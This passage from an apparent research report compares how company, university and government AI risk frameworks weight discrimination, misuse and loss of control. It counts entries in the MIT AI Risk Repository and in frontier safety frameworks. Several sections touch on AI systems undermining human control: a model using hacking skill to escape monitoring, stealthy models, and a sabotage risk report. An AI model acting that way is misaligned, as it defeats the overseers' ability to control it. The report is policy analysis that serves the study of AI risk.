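The reviews are also not fully independent of each other. Corrêa and colleagues took many of their documents from Zeng and colleagues' online collection, and Schiff and colleagues checked their own collection against the list in Jobin's review. Two reviews may therefore agree because they cover some of the same documents.

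*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adds some evidence on how industry and government documents treat loss of control and misuse. It reports that these documents systematically overlook future systems and the risks of greater capabilities, and that few express caution about weapons. Google and DeepMind were exceptions because they ruled out working on AI weapons and surveillance systems, but those promises covered the companies' own conduct, not what customers might do with AI.

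### Documents from 2023 onward

A brief search found no study that repeats Schiff and colleagues' comparison with documents from 2023 onward, though one may exist. The newer reviews it found do not compare sectors. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) covers policies and guidelines from 2018 to 2025, but only those of supranational bodies. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) is also limited to one kind of issuer, and the earlier comparisons it describes are between jurisdictions such as China, the European Union and the United States.

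The documents that Schiff and colleagues scored date from more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, so their finding that every sector neglected AGI may be out of date. Several AI companies have since published frontier safety frameworks, which discuss dangerous capabilities at length. But these are a different type of document, so they can't show whether the companies changed their priorities or only began to write about an old concern in a new place. Scoring the same companies' current ethics principles on the same 25 topics would help to answer that question.

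## The MIT AI Risk Repository sorted by author

The MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues' review of frameworks, is much more recent than the collections of ethics principles. All but five of its 74 documents appeared in 2021 or later. They also classify risks instead of stating values, which makes them more relevant to the claim that authorship shapes which risks frameworks emphasize.

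Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted them in two ways. One scheme classifies risks by cause, recording whether the document attributes the harm to a human or an AI system, whether it presents the harm as intentional, and whether it places the cause before or after release. The other sorts risks into the 24 categories, which are grouped into seven domains.

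The MIT AI Risk Repository project also recorded what kind of organization each document came from, but it did not compare the risks that different kinds of organization mention. Its updates, *Repository Updates* (2024) and *Repository Update* (2025), describe the added frameworks one by one and do not make that comparison either. The largest synthesis of AI risk frameworks therefore does not test whether authorship shapes which risks a framework emphasizes.

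A rough test is still possible, because one supplementary table gives each document's type of organization and another marks the categories it mentions.

### A count by author type

The count below is this report's own and uses the labels in the 2026 list, which assign 15 documents to industry, 40 to universities and 18 to governments, the United Nations and NGOs. It leaves out the one remaining document, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, because its label is mixed.

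Four of the 24 categories stand in for the four kinds of risk in the claim: unfair discrimination for fairness harm, inequality and worse jobs for societal harm, cyberattacks and weapons for misuse, and AI pursuing its own goals for loss of control. The match is imperfect. In the April 2025 version, for example, 76% of the entries on cyberattacks and weapons listed humans as the cause, but 15% listed AI.

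| Documents that mention | Industry (15) | University (40) | Government, UN and NGO (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 10 (67%) | 22 (55%) | 13 (72%) |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 8 (53%) | 14 (35%) | 8 (44%) |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 11 (73%) | 18 (45%) | 13 (72%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 4 (27%) | 20 (50%) | 10 (56%) |
| Mean number of categories (out of 24) | 10.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 |

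As a check, the same method reproduces the totals that Slattery and colleagues published for all four categories in April 2025. (Those totals exclude two documents with no risks that the team could code. The table includes both, which lowers the percentages in the last two columns slightly.)

Companies mention cyberattacks and weapons more often than universities do, which fits the claim. But they also mention discrimination and inequality more often, which contradicts it. Loss of control is the only one of the four risks that universities mention more often. We can't infer much about safety researchers from this, because the labels record sector but not research community.

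The last column combines documents from governments, NGOs and the United Nations. All five government documents mention discrimination, four mention AI pursuing its own goals, and three mention cyberattacks and weapons. Of the 12 NGO documents, nine mention cyberattacks and weapons, seven mention discrimination, and five mention AI pursuing its own goals. One of those 12 comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which is actually a government body. The United Nations document mentions all three risks.

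### Adjusting for breadth

Company documents in the repository cover about ten categories on average, and university documents cover about seven. Schiff and colleagues found the reverse in ethics principles, where companies covered the fewest topics. The likely reason for the difference is that most of the repository's company documents are research papers, often long ones, and few resemble a corporate statement of values.

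A document that covers more categories is more likely to mention any given one, so the percentages in the table partly measure breadth. One way to adjust for this is to add up all the category mentions in a group and see how they divide:

$$\text{share of mentions} = \frac{\text{documents in the group that mention the category}}{\text{category mentions in the group, all 24 categories}}$$

The 15 company documents have 151 category mentions in total, and the 40 university documents have 277. Cyberattacks and weapons make up 7.3% of the company mentions (11 of 151) and 6.5% of the university mentions (18 of 277), so most of the difference disappears. Discrimination makes up 6.6% of mentions for companies and 7.9% for universities, so the university share is now slightly higher. Inequality makes up about 5% in both groups. Only AI pursuing its own goals still differs clearly, at 2.6% for companies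 and 7.2% for universities.

Besides cyberattacks and weapons, the repository has two misuse categories: disinformation and surveillance, and fraud and scams. These data support the claim most strongly when all three categories are combined. Fourteen of the 15 company documents (93%) mention at least one kind of misuse, compared with 24 of the 40 university documents (60%).

Breadth can explain perhaps half of that gap. A document that covered 10 of the 24 categories at random would include at least one of the three misuse categories 82% of the time, compared with 66% for a document that covered 7. The three categories also make up a larger share of mentions for companies (21%) than for universities (16%). The data therefore somewhat support the idea that companies put more weight on misuse, though the difference is modest.

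All of these figures are based on whether a document mentions a risk at all, which is a weak measure of emphasis. A better test would be to calculate the share of each document's entries that concern misuse and average those shares by sector. Another researcher could do this with the repository's public spreadsheet, which lists every risk with its source.

### What 15 documents can show

The gap between companies and universities on cyberattacks and weapons is 28 percentage points, which sounds large. The standard error, a measure of how far a gap might stray by chance, is:

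$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.73 for the 15 company documents and $p_2$ is 0.45 for the 40 university ones, so the standard error is about 14 points. Allowing the usual two standard errors either way, the true gap could be anywhere from near zero to more than 50 points. Under an exact test, which suits small groups better, a result at least this unusual would still occur about 8% of the time if the two sectors were equally likely to mention these risks.

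The other gaps are smaller, at 12 points for discrimination, 18 for inequality and 23 for AI pursuing its own goals, with standard errors of 14 or 15 points. Halving the standard errors would take four times as many documents, meaning 60 from companies and 160 from universities.

The gap for misuse as a whole is more robust, at 33 points with a standard error of 10 and a p-value of about 0.02 on the exact test. But someone who tries several ways of grouping the categories is likely to find one such result by chance.

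These calculations also assume that the documents are independent, but the company documents are not. Six of the 15 come from Google DeepMind. Two of those, a 2021 preprint and a 2022 conference paper, present versions of the same taxonomy and cover the same 13 categories, so the count includes one set of judgments twice.

All six DeepMind documents mention cyberattacks and weapons, compared with five of the nine from other companies. Without DeepMind, the company figure falls from 73% to 56%, and the gap with universities shrinks to 11 points. The original figure therefore mostly reflects one laboratory rather than industry as a whole. DeepMind lowers the company figure for discrimination, which three of its six documents mention, compared with seven of the other nine.

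The university group is larger but very mixed. Of its 40 documents, 13 mention discrimination but not AI pursuing its own goals, 11 do the reverse, 9 mention both and 7 mention neither. If the two topics were unrelated, about 11 documents would mention both, so authors seem to have at most a slight tendency to choose one topic or the other. The split between ethics and safety research would suggest a stronger tendency. It may be weak here because the repository's selection favors broad documents, whose authors try to cover everything.

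Readers may also be surprised that Critch and Russell's paper has no mark for AI pursuing its own goals, since it warns of human extinction. Its marks are for cyberattacks and weapons, competitive pressure, weak governance, and lack of capability or robustness. The coding is defensible because the paper sorts harms by accountability. DeepMind's *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) also lacks a mark for AI pursuing its own goals, though it has marks for weapons and dangerous capabilities. If a mark for either dangerous capabilities or AI pursuing its own goals counted as concern about loss of control, the company figure would rise from 27% to 33% and the university figure from 50% to 53%.

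### How documents got into the repository

Standard errors measure chance variation in random samples, but the repository's documents are not a random sample. Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that mainly propose a structured classification of AI risks across several places and industries. They searched for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". A paper that used only "bias" or "fairness" in those fields, and none of the three risk terms, would not have matched.

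They also excluded documents about a single category of risk, giving the example of work that deals only with types of unfair decisions. This rule removes much of the specialist research on fairness, most of which probably comes from universities. It should also remove specialist work on misuse, but at least two such documents got in through expert recommendations: *GenAI against humanity* (2024), from the University of Southern California, which is about "nefarious applications", and *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), from DeepMind.

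Recommendations supplied 40 of the 74 documents, the original database search supplied 21, and following citations supplied 13. All 31 documents added since the first version in August 2024 came from recommendations. The team asks authors whose documents are included for suggestions, takes proposals from the public through a form, and asks other experts informally. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, at least one reviewer screens each proposal, and the team keeps a public record of what it accepts and rejects. Outsiders can therefore inspect the process, but the collection can still reflect who knows about the project and whom the team talks to.

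The route by which a document arrived goes with large differences in content:

| Documents that mention | Database search (21) | Recommendation (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 17 (81%) | 22 (55%) |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 10 (48%) | 27 (68%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 10 (48%) | 19 (48%) |

(This table includes the document from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which came from a recommendation.)

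The 26-point gap on discrimination is more than twice the gap between companies and universities. Timing may explain part of it, since the team ran its database search in April 2024 and many of the recommended documents are newer. How the team found a document seems to predict its contents at least as well as the author's sector does.

How a document entered the collection also affects the one difference between companies and universities that remained after adjusting for breadth. Among documents from the database search, 3 of 7 from companies (43%) and 5 of 12 from universities (42%) mention AI pursuing its own goals. The whole difference comes from documents found in other ways, where 1 of 8 from companies and 15 of 28 from universities mention it. These groups are tiny, but the difference disappears in the most systematic part of the collection, so it is not a safe basis for a general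 rule about companies.

### The missing frontier safety frameworks

The list has no documents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. DeepMind appears only through research papers, and its frontier safety framework is absent. In their introduction, Slattery and colleagues give plans from Anthropic and DeepMind as examples of risk plans that fail to address a comprehensive set of risks. But they exclude documents that focus on how an organization assesses risks, which probably rules out most frontier safety frameworks.

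Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is the one near exception. It sets out six stages, from identifying risks to governance, and includes thresholds. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the first stage also sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, which is presumably why the framework qualified. It covers nine of the 24 categories, including weapons and AI pursuing its own goals, but not discrimination.

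Usage policies are missing too, although some of their content is included indirectly. One of the company documents, *AI risk categorization decoded* (2024), builds its taxonomy from government regulations and the policies of 16 AI developers.

These gaps could change the results completely. Suppose the repository added ten frontier safety frameworks from companies, and that all ten mentioned weapons and AI pursuing its own goals but none mentioned discrimination. The company figures would then change as follows:

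| Documents that mention | Companies now | With ten frameworks added | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 67% | 40% | 55% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 73% | 84% | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 27% | 56% | 50% |

Companies would now mention discrimination less than universities do, instead of more, and loss of control slightly more, instead of less. Real frameworks would vary more than these imaginary ones, and a coder might classify some of their content as dangerous capabilities. Still, the reversals would come only from changing the types of document in the collection, since nobody's priorities would have changed. The count above is therefore best read as a comparison of company researchers with university researchers, and it can't show which risks companies as organizations choose to act on.

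### A scheme that began with a company's taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues developed the categories through best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers try to sort their data with an existing framework and revise the framework wherever the data do not fit. They started with DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models because people cited it often and its categories were among the most comprehensive available.

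Its 20 risks included discrimination, privacy leaks, fraud and damage to creative work, but not AI systems escaping human control. When a team member tried to sort 100 risks from the database into this scheme, the ones that didn't fit were most often failures and safety problems in AI systems and attacks on their security. The team added a seventh domain for system safety and categories for security, competitive pressure and weak governance.

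After sorting a second set of 100 risks, the team added a category for the welfare of AI systems. After sorting the remaining 577, it split loss of control into two categories, one for AI that pursues its own goals and one for AI that has dangerous capabilities. The scheme had 23 categories at the end of 2024, and a category for risks from interacting AI systems later brought it to 24.

These revisions dealt with the most obvious omissions, so the repository does not reflect only DeepMind's 2022 view of AI risk. But Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a borrowed framework creates a particular "lens", and the original structure is still visible. Misuse has three categories, as do discrimination and toxic content, while AI pursuing its own goals has one. A survey that describes many ways for AI systems to become misaligned can therefore look narrow. For example, *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive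 Survey* (2023), from Peking University, covers only three categories.

The scheme also suits documents that resemble the one the team started from, which was one of three DeepMind taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and her co-authors. These three cover 13.7 categories on average. Without them, the average for company documents falls from 10.1 to 9.2, still well above the university average of 6.9. The scheme's origin probably explains some, but not most, of the companies' greater breadth.

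## Company documents and misuse

Most of the company documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository are research papers, but companies also publish safety frameworks, usage policies and reports for investors. If all these types of document stressed misuse, company authorship would be the natural explanation, but if only some did, the type of document would be a better one.

### Twelve frontier safety frameworks

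METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers write down which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve companies had written policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists the threats each policy covers.

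| Risk | Companies that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, or AI operating on its own | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, is missing from the first row. The South Korean company Naver is missing from the second, although its general category of misuse might include cyberattacks.

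All twelve policies cover some form of misuse, which fits the claim about companies. But eight also cover automated AI research, loss of control or both. The other four came from Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42.

This type of document came from a nonprofit in the safety community, not from industry. Developers are meant to use it to list capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, so biased hiring would rarely appear in one, whoever wrote it.

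NVIDIA and Cohere are the two exceptions on discrimination. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale as a risk, and Silva and Oduro report that it triggers mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere includes illegal discriminatory outcomes among the harms that can arise when customers use its models normally. METR notes that both companies emphasize risks in particular fields of use and do not cover only catastrophes.

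By METR's count, they are also two of the three companies whose policies have no capability thresholds (Naver is the third). The two facts are probably related, because capability thresholds are designed for dangers that grow as a model becomes more able, and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one.

Although the format makes discrimination awkward to include, a company could still set a threshold for it by measuring outcomes. Silva and Oduro point out that most frameworks have no trigger for a model that performs worse for some racial groups, or that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. Such gaps are often easier to measure than a model's ability to help build a weapon, as the false match rates of the British police's facial recognition tool show.

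### Five current frameworks

Several companies have revised their policies since METR compared them. The next table covers five current policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and the framework from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2026), which took effect on June 30. "Yes" means the risk has its own threshold or category.

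| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | Exploratory | No | Yes, without details |
| Loss of control | Yes | Under study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-accelerated research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the five documents has a category for discrimination. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each state that other policies or practices deal with risks outside the framework, so they may address fairness elsewhere, but they leave it out of the documents they use to decide whether they may release a model.

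Anthropic's thresholds fit the claim about misuse least well. Two of the four concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers AI that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists able to design new ones. The remaining two cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and AI that automates research. None covers cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework.

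Anthropic is still concerned about hacking. In June 2026, a month before the current version took effect, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for legislation that would require developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations. The company's two lists, published within weeks of each other, therefore differ on one of the most widely discussed forms of misuse.

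The table also gives a rough share for misuse. Its first three rows are forms of misuse, so a company that covered all five rows would have a misuse share of 60%. Excluding categories under study, the shares are 33% for Anthropic, 60% for Google DeepMind, 67% for both OpenAI and Meta, and 75% for xAI, for an average of 60%. By this measure, the companies on average emphasize misuse no more than a company covering all five rows would.

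These shares are coarse, so they depend heavily on how the rows are defined. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so counting thresholds instead of rows would raise its share from 33% to 50%.

### AI-accelerated research

The last row of the table is the hardest to classify because the companies define it by a speed or a skill rather than by a harm.

Anthropic's threshold has two alternative conditions. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is that AI progress doubles in speed, or that Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently. The combined gain is ninefold, so a doubled rate would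 mean a gain of about

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

times in a single year.

OpenAI has a "high" level and a more serious "critical" one. A model reaches the critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A model reaches Google DeepMind's top level if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

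The companies warn of different consequences. OpenAI warns that its oversight might fail to keep up, which would risk the loss of human control of the AI system. Google DeepMind names misuse, misalignment and wider structural risks. Anthropic refers to threats to international security and rapid disruption of the global balance of power, which would be a societal harm.

Anthropic also recommends that developers at this level have internal controls on their own staff strong enough that even the chief executive could not easily get around the rules on using the company's models. A chief executive who used AI to seize power would be misusing it under this report's definition, so the same threshold also guards against misuse.

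A coder could reasonably classify this row as either misuse or loss of control. The first choice would raise OpenAI's misuse share from 67% to 100%, and the second would mean that all five companies cover loss of control.

Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty. OpenAI counts hacking skill as a danger partly because a model might use it to escape the company's monitoring. xAI says many loss-of-control scenarios assume hacking abilities that it already tracks under malicious use.

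### The safeguards behind the categories

How much a category matters depends on what a company must do when a model falls into it. Misuse looks more prominent by this measure.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve specific protections against known chemical and biological weapons, including programs that screen for dangerous requests, access controls, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the company itself plans to report regularly on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk.

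Anthropic (2026) published one such report in February, on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, after finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research. The company's plan for automated research goes beyond such reports and includes logs of all critical AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. Still, a promise to describe a risk is weaker than a promise to keep a particular safeguard in place.

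xAI states its emphasis openly. It "particularly focuses" on malicious use and on attempts to get around its safeguards, and it calls exact scenarios for loss of control speculative. It does train its models against deception and test them in controlled environments, so it hasn't dismissed the risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports this reading across the industry. It rates safeguards against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped" because most companies describe open research directions instead of measures they will take. The review also gives reason for caution about every category, since all the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

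Google DeepMind recommends security levels for its models using a scale from the research institute RAND, on which higher levels mean protection against more capable attackers. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for all three kinds of misuse, level 3 for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for AI that fully automates that research. Its strictest recommendation is therefore outside its misuse section, although one reason it gives for that recommendation is that attackers could steal such a model and use it.

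OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with a "high" level of skill in biology, chemistry or hacking. For hacking, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, the "high" level requires only better security. If a model reaches the "critical" level in any of these areas, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

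These levels have begun to matter in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI evaluated Astra, then an upcoming model, and concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### OpenAI drops persuasion

Companies revise these frameworks often, and the revisions show whether the companies' priorities are stable. The best-known change came in April 2025, when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that people use AI to manipulate others' beliefs on a large scale.

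OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI added that many problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI continued to address persuasion outside its safety framework. It pointed to its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Because the risk had moved to other types of documents, someone who read only the safety framework would think OpenAI had stopped caring about this form of misuse.

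In the same revision, OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects, reasoning that it could not fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. It also split up the older "model autonomy" category. Self-improvement became its own tracked risk, while the abilities to act for long periods without direction and to self-replicate joined the research list.

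OpenAI therefore reduced its formal tracking of two kinds of misuse and two kinds of loss of control in the same revision. The company presented the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The revision doesn't show OpenAI shifting its emphasis toward misuse.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind added manipulation to the third version of its framework on September 22, 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

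Under the new threshold described in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a model qualifies if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The current version of the framework labels the threshold exploratory.

The two companies may judge the danger of manipulation similarly, even though Google DeepMind lists it with modest safeguards and OpenAI leaves it out. Google DeepMind accepts that manipulation causes harm more slowly than the other risks and that society can defend itself, and treats both as reasons against costly security measures. OpenAI's criteria exclude harms that are slow and reversible.

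OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to disagree about testing for manipulation. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release is often a better answer than testing models beforehand. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed an experiment to measure how well a model can manipulate people and how readily it does so. Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to one of three groups: a comparison group without AI, AI with explicit steering, or AI without explicit steering. They then record the participants' attitudes again and observe their behavior.

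### The revisions of 2026

Most of the scope changes in 2026 added risks other than weapons and hacking.

- Google DeepMind's April version added lower thresholds, meant to catch less extreme dangers sooner. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would be significant but not severe. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company can't rule out their significantly undermining human control.
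- Meta replaced its earlier framework, which had covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta announced a new section on loss of control.
- The contents page of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control separately from advanced autonomy, which METR had listed in the earlier version.
- The framework that xAI (2025) issued on December 31 discussed two major categories, malicious use and loss of control. Its June 2026 successor names four, the new one being manipulation. It has a section on how xAI addresses each of the other three but none on manipulation.

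OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28 that the second document explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework covers cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI removed manipulation from one framework in 2025, but it appeared in another a year later. OpenAI has still set out three tiers of danger only for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, not for manipulation, and it calls its approach exploratory.

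The two OpenAI documents also set different severity thresholds. The legal document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

xAI credits its four categories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI wrote its second framework partly to comply with the same code. When companies take their categories from a regulator, the list is weak evidence of their own priorities. xAI's remark that it focuses particularly on malicious use is better evidence, because nothing in the list of four categories required it.

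### Three taxonomies from DeepMind

Authors have more freedom in research taxonomies than in policies. If working for a company led people to stress misuse, that emphasis should appear in their taxonomies. Three taxonomies led by DeepMind researchers have quite different emphases.

The broadest company document is by Laura Weidinger and her co-authors. It first appeared in 2021 as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, and it begins with discrimination. In the 2022 version, four of the 20 narrower risks are malicious uses and four concern discrimination, or 20% each.

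*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane led in 2023, focuses on dangerous capabilities such as hacking, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons and self-replication. The paper recommends testing whether a model has these capabilities and whether it tends to use them harmfully. The first kind of test is relevant to both misuse and loss of control, while the second is mainly relevant to loss of control. The paper does not cover discrimination.

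*Generative AI Misuse*, a 2024 paper led by Nahema Marchal, classifies about 200 reported cases of people misusing AI, for example to impersonate someone. Misuse has a 100% share because it was the subject of the study.

| Paper | Subject | Share of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and co-authors, 2022 | Harms from language models | 20% |
| Shevlane and co-authors, 2023 | Dangerous capabilities | Unclear, since most could serve misuse or loss of control |
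| Marchal and co-authors, 2024 | Reported misuse | 100% |

The employer is the same in all three rows, so it can't explain the differences. The research question explains them much better. (Shevlane's co-authors also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, so his paper is a DeepMind document only under a rule that looks at the lead author.)

DeepMind funded work on discrimination, dangerous capabilities and misuse within about three years. The company may decide which questions its researchers study, but if so, its choices were not limited to misuse.

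A risk can also take a long time to move from research into policy. Shevlane and his co-authors listed persuasion as a dangerous capability in 2023. Google DeepMind's first safety framework left it out a year later, and the company didn't add a threshold for it until September 2025.

### Reports for investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must tell investors about the main risks to their business. These disclosures have a different purpose from safety frameworks. A harm to the public belongs in them if it could cost the company money, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

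Company documents can emphasize fairness and other risks that don't require a malicious user. Microsoft warned in its annual report for 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed and that datasets may contain biased information. It added that AI products with controversial effects on human rights, privacy or employment could damage its brand.

The public documents that Saeri and colleagues studied are broader evidence of what companies stress than one old report. In these documents, large listed companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment. Yet none of the five frameworks compared above has a category for discrimination, while all five deal with loss of control in some form. Part of this contrast comes from the sample, because Saeri and colleagues looked at many more companies, most of which have no frontier safety framework.

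A proper test would calculate what share of the AI risks in many companies' filings concerns misuse. It would also need to separate new warnings from standard wording that lawyers copy from year to year.

### Where misuse comes first

Companies emphasize misuse most clearly in their usage policies, which consist mostly of rules for customers. Their frontier safety frameworks also generally emphasize misuse more than fairness. These frameworks have more developed safeguards for misuse than for loss of control, but misuse is only slightly more prominent in their lists of risk categories, and the 2026 revisions have narrowed that difference. Among DeepMind's taxonomies, only the one about misuse puts misuse first. Limited evidence suggests that discrimination is more prominent in listed companies' public documents than in most safety frameworks.

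Before attributing a company document's emphasis on misuse to corporate authorship, a reader would need to compare it with a document of the same type from academia or government. This is difficult for frontier safety frameworks because universities don't release frontier models and have little reason to write such frameworks.

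## University research on fairness and safety research on loss of control

Universities and companies both publish many research papers, so the two sectors can be compared within one type of document. The AI ethics and AI safety communities can be compared in the same way.

### Universities and companies

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model then sorted each of these into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

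Company papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues overstate this division when they write that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias research. They themselves cite DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, which begins with discrimination, as a notable exception to the companies' general neglect of AI in use.

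Still, the result fits the claim that academics stress fairness more than companies do. It also reverses the pattern in the MIT AI Risk Repository, where company documents mentioned discrimination more often than university ones. Unlike the repository's broad surveys, an ordinary research paper has one subject, so a collection of such papers better shows what people in each sector work on.

The collection covers only part of fairness research because Strauss and colleagues searched for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which would miss most work on older systems that score borrowers or recognize faces. Including that work would probably raise the universities' total.

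The companies' focus on alignment is also hard to interpret because the category includes both loss-of-control problems, such as deception and power-seeking by AI systems, and work on making a model functional and helpful. By this definition, a company that trains its chatbot to follow instructions better is doing alignment research as well as improving its product.

### Risks of AI in use

Strauss and colleagues also searched all 9,439 papers for words connected with risks that arise once people are using AI products. Universities had more papers on every topic, but they also published more in general. After splitting credit among institutions, there were 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers, or about 2.3 to 1. (Strauss and colleagues give the ratio as 2.5, which matches their counts if the safety papers are left out.)

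The last column of the table adjusts for this. It gives the number of papers companies would have published on a topic at the universities' rate:

$$\text{expected company papers} = \text{university papers on the topic} \times \frac{1{,}527}{3{,}578}$$

| Topic | Universities | Companies | Companies at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
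| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Flattery, addiction and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Companies published about a third as many papers on misinformation as they would have at the universities' rate, and well under half as many on medicine. Both gaps are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Companies published twice as many papers as expected at that rate on accuracy, which includes false statements that a model presents as fact. The last four topics have too few papers to show much.

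The misinformation result seems to only partly support the claim that academics stress societal harm while companies stress misuse. The keywords for that topic also include "phishing", "spam" and "disinformation", which usually involve someone using AI to deceive people, so part of what universities study more is misuse.

The medical result is weaker evidence about risk. The medical keywords include "hospital" and "clinician", which would match a paper on how AI can help doctors, and only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety and reliability research.

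Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers matched any of these topics. The true shares are probably higher, since a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Even so, neither sector published much on the risks of AI in use, so the two differ less here than the claim implies.

Published papers are also an incomplete record of what companies study. Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind has slowed the release of research to keep its competitive edge. They also note that companies' occasional disclosures about risk focus almost exclusively on malicious use. The companies' research papers do not have this focus, so a company's priorities can seem different depending on whether one reads its disclosures or its research.

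Company papers in the collection averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. Someone who follows citations will therefore see more of the companies' priorities than someone who reads the whole collection.

### Ethics papers and safety papers

Silva and Oduro compared research communities instead of employers. They found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

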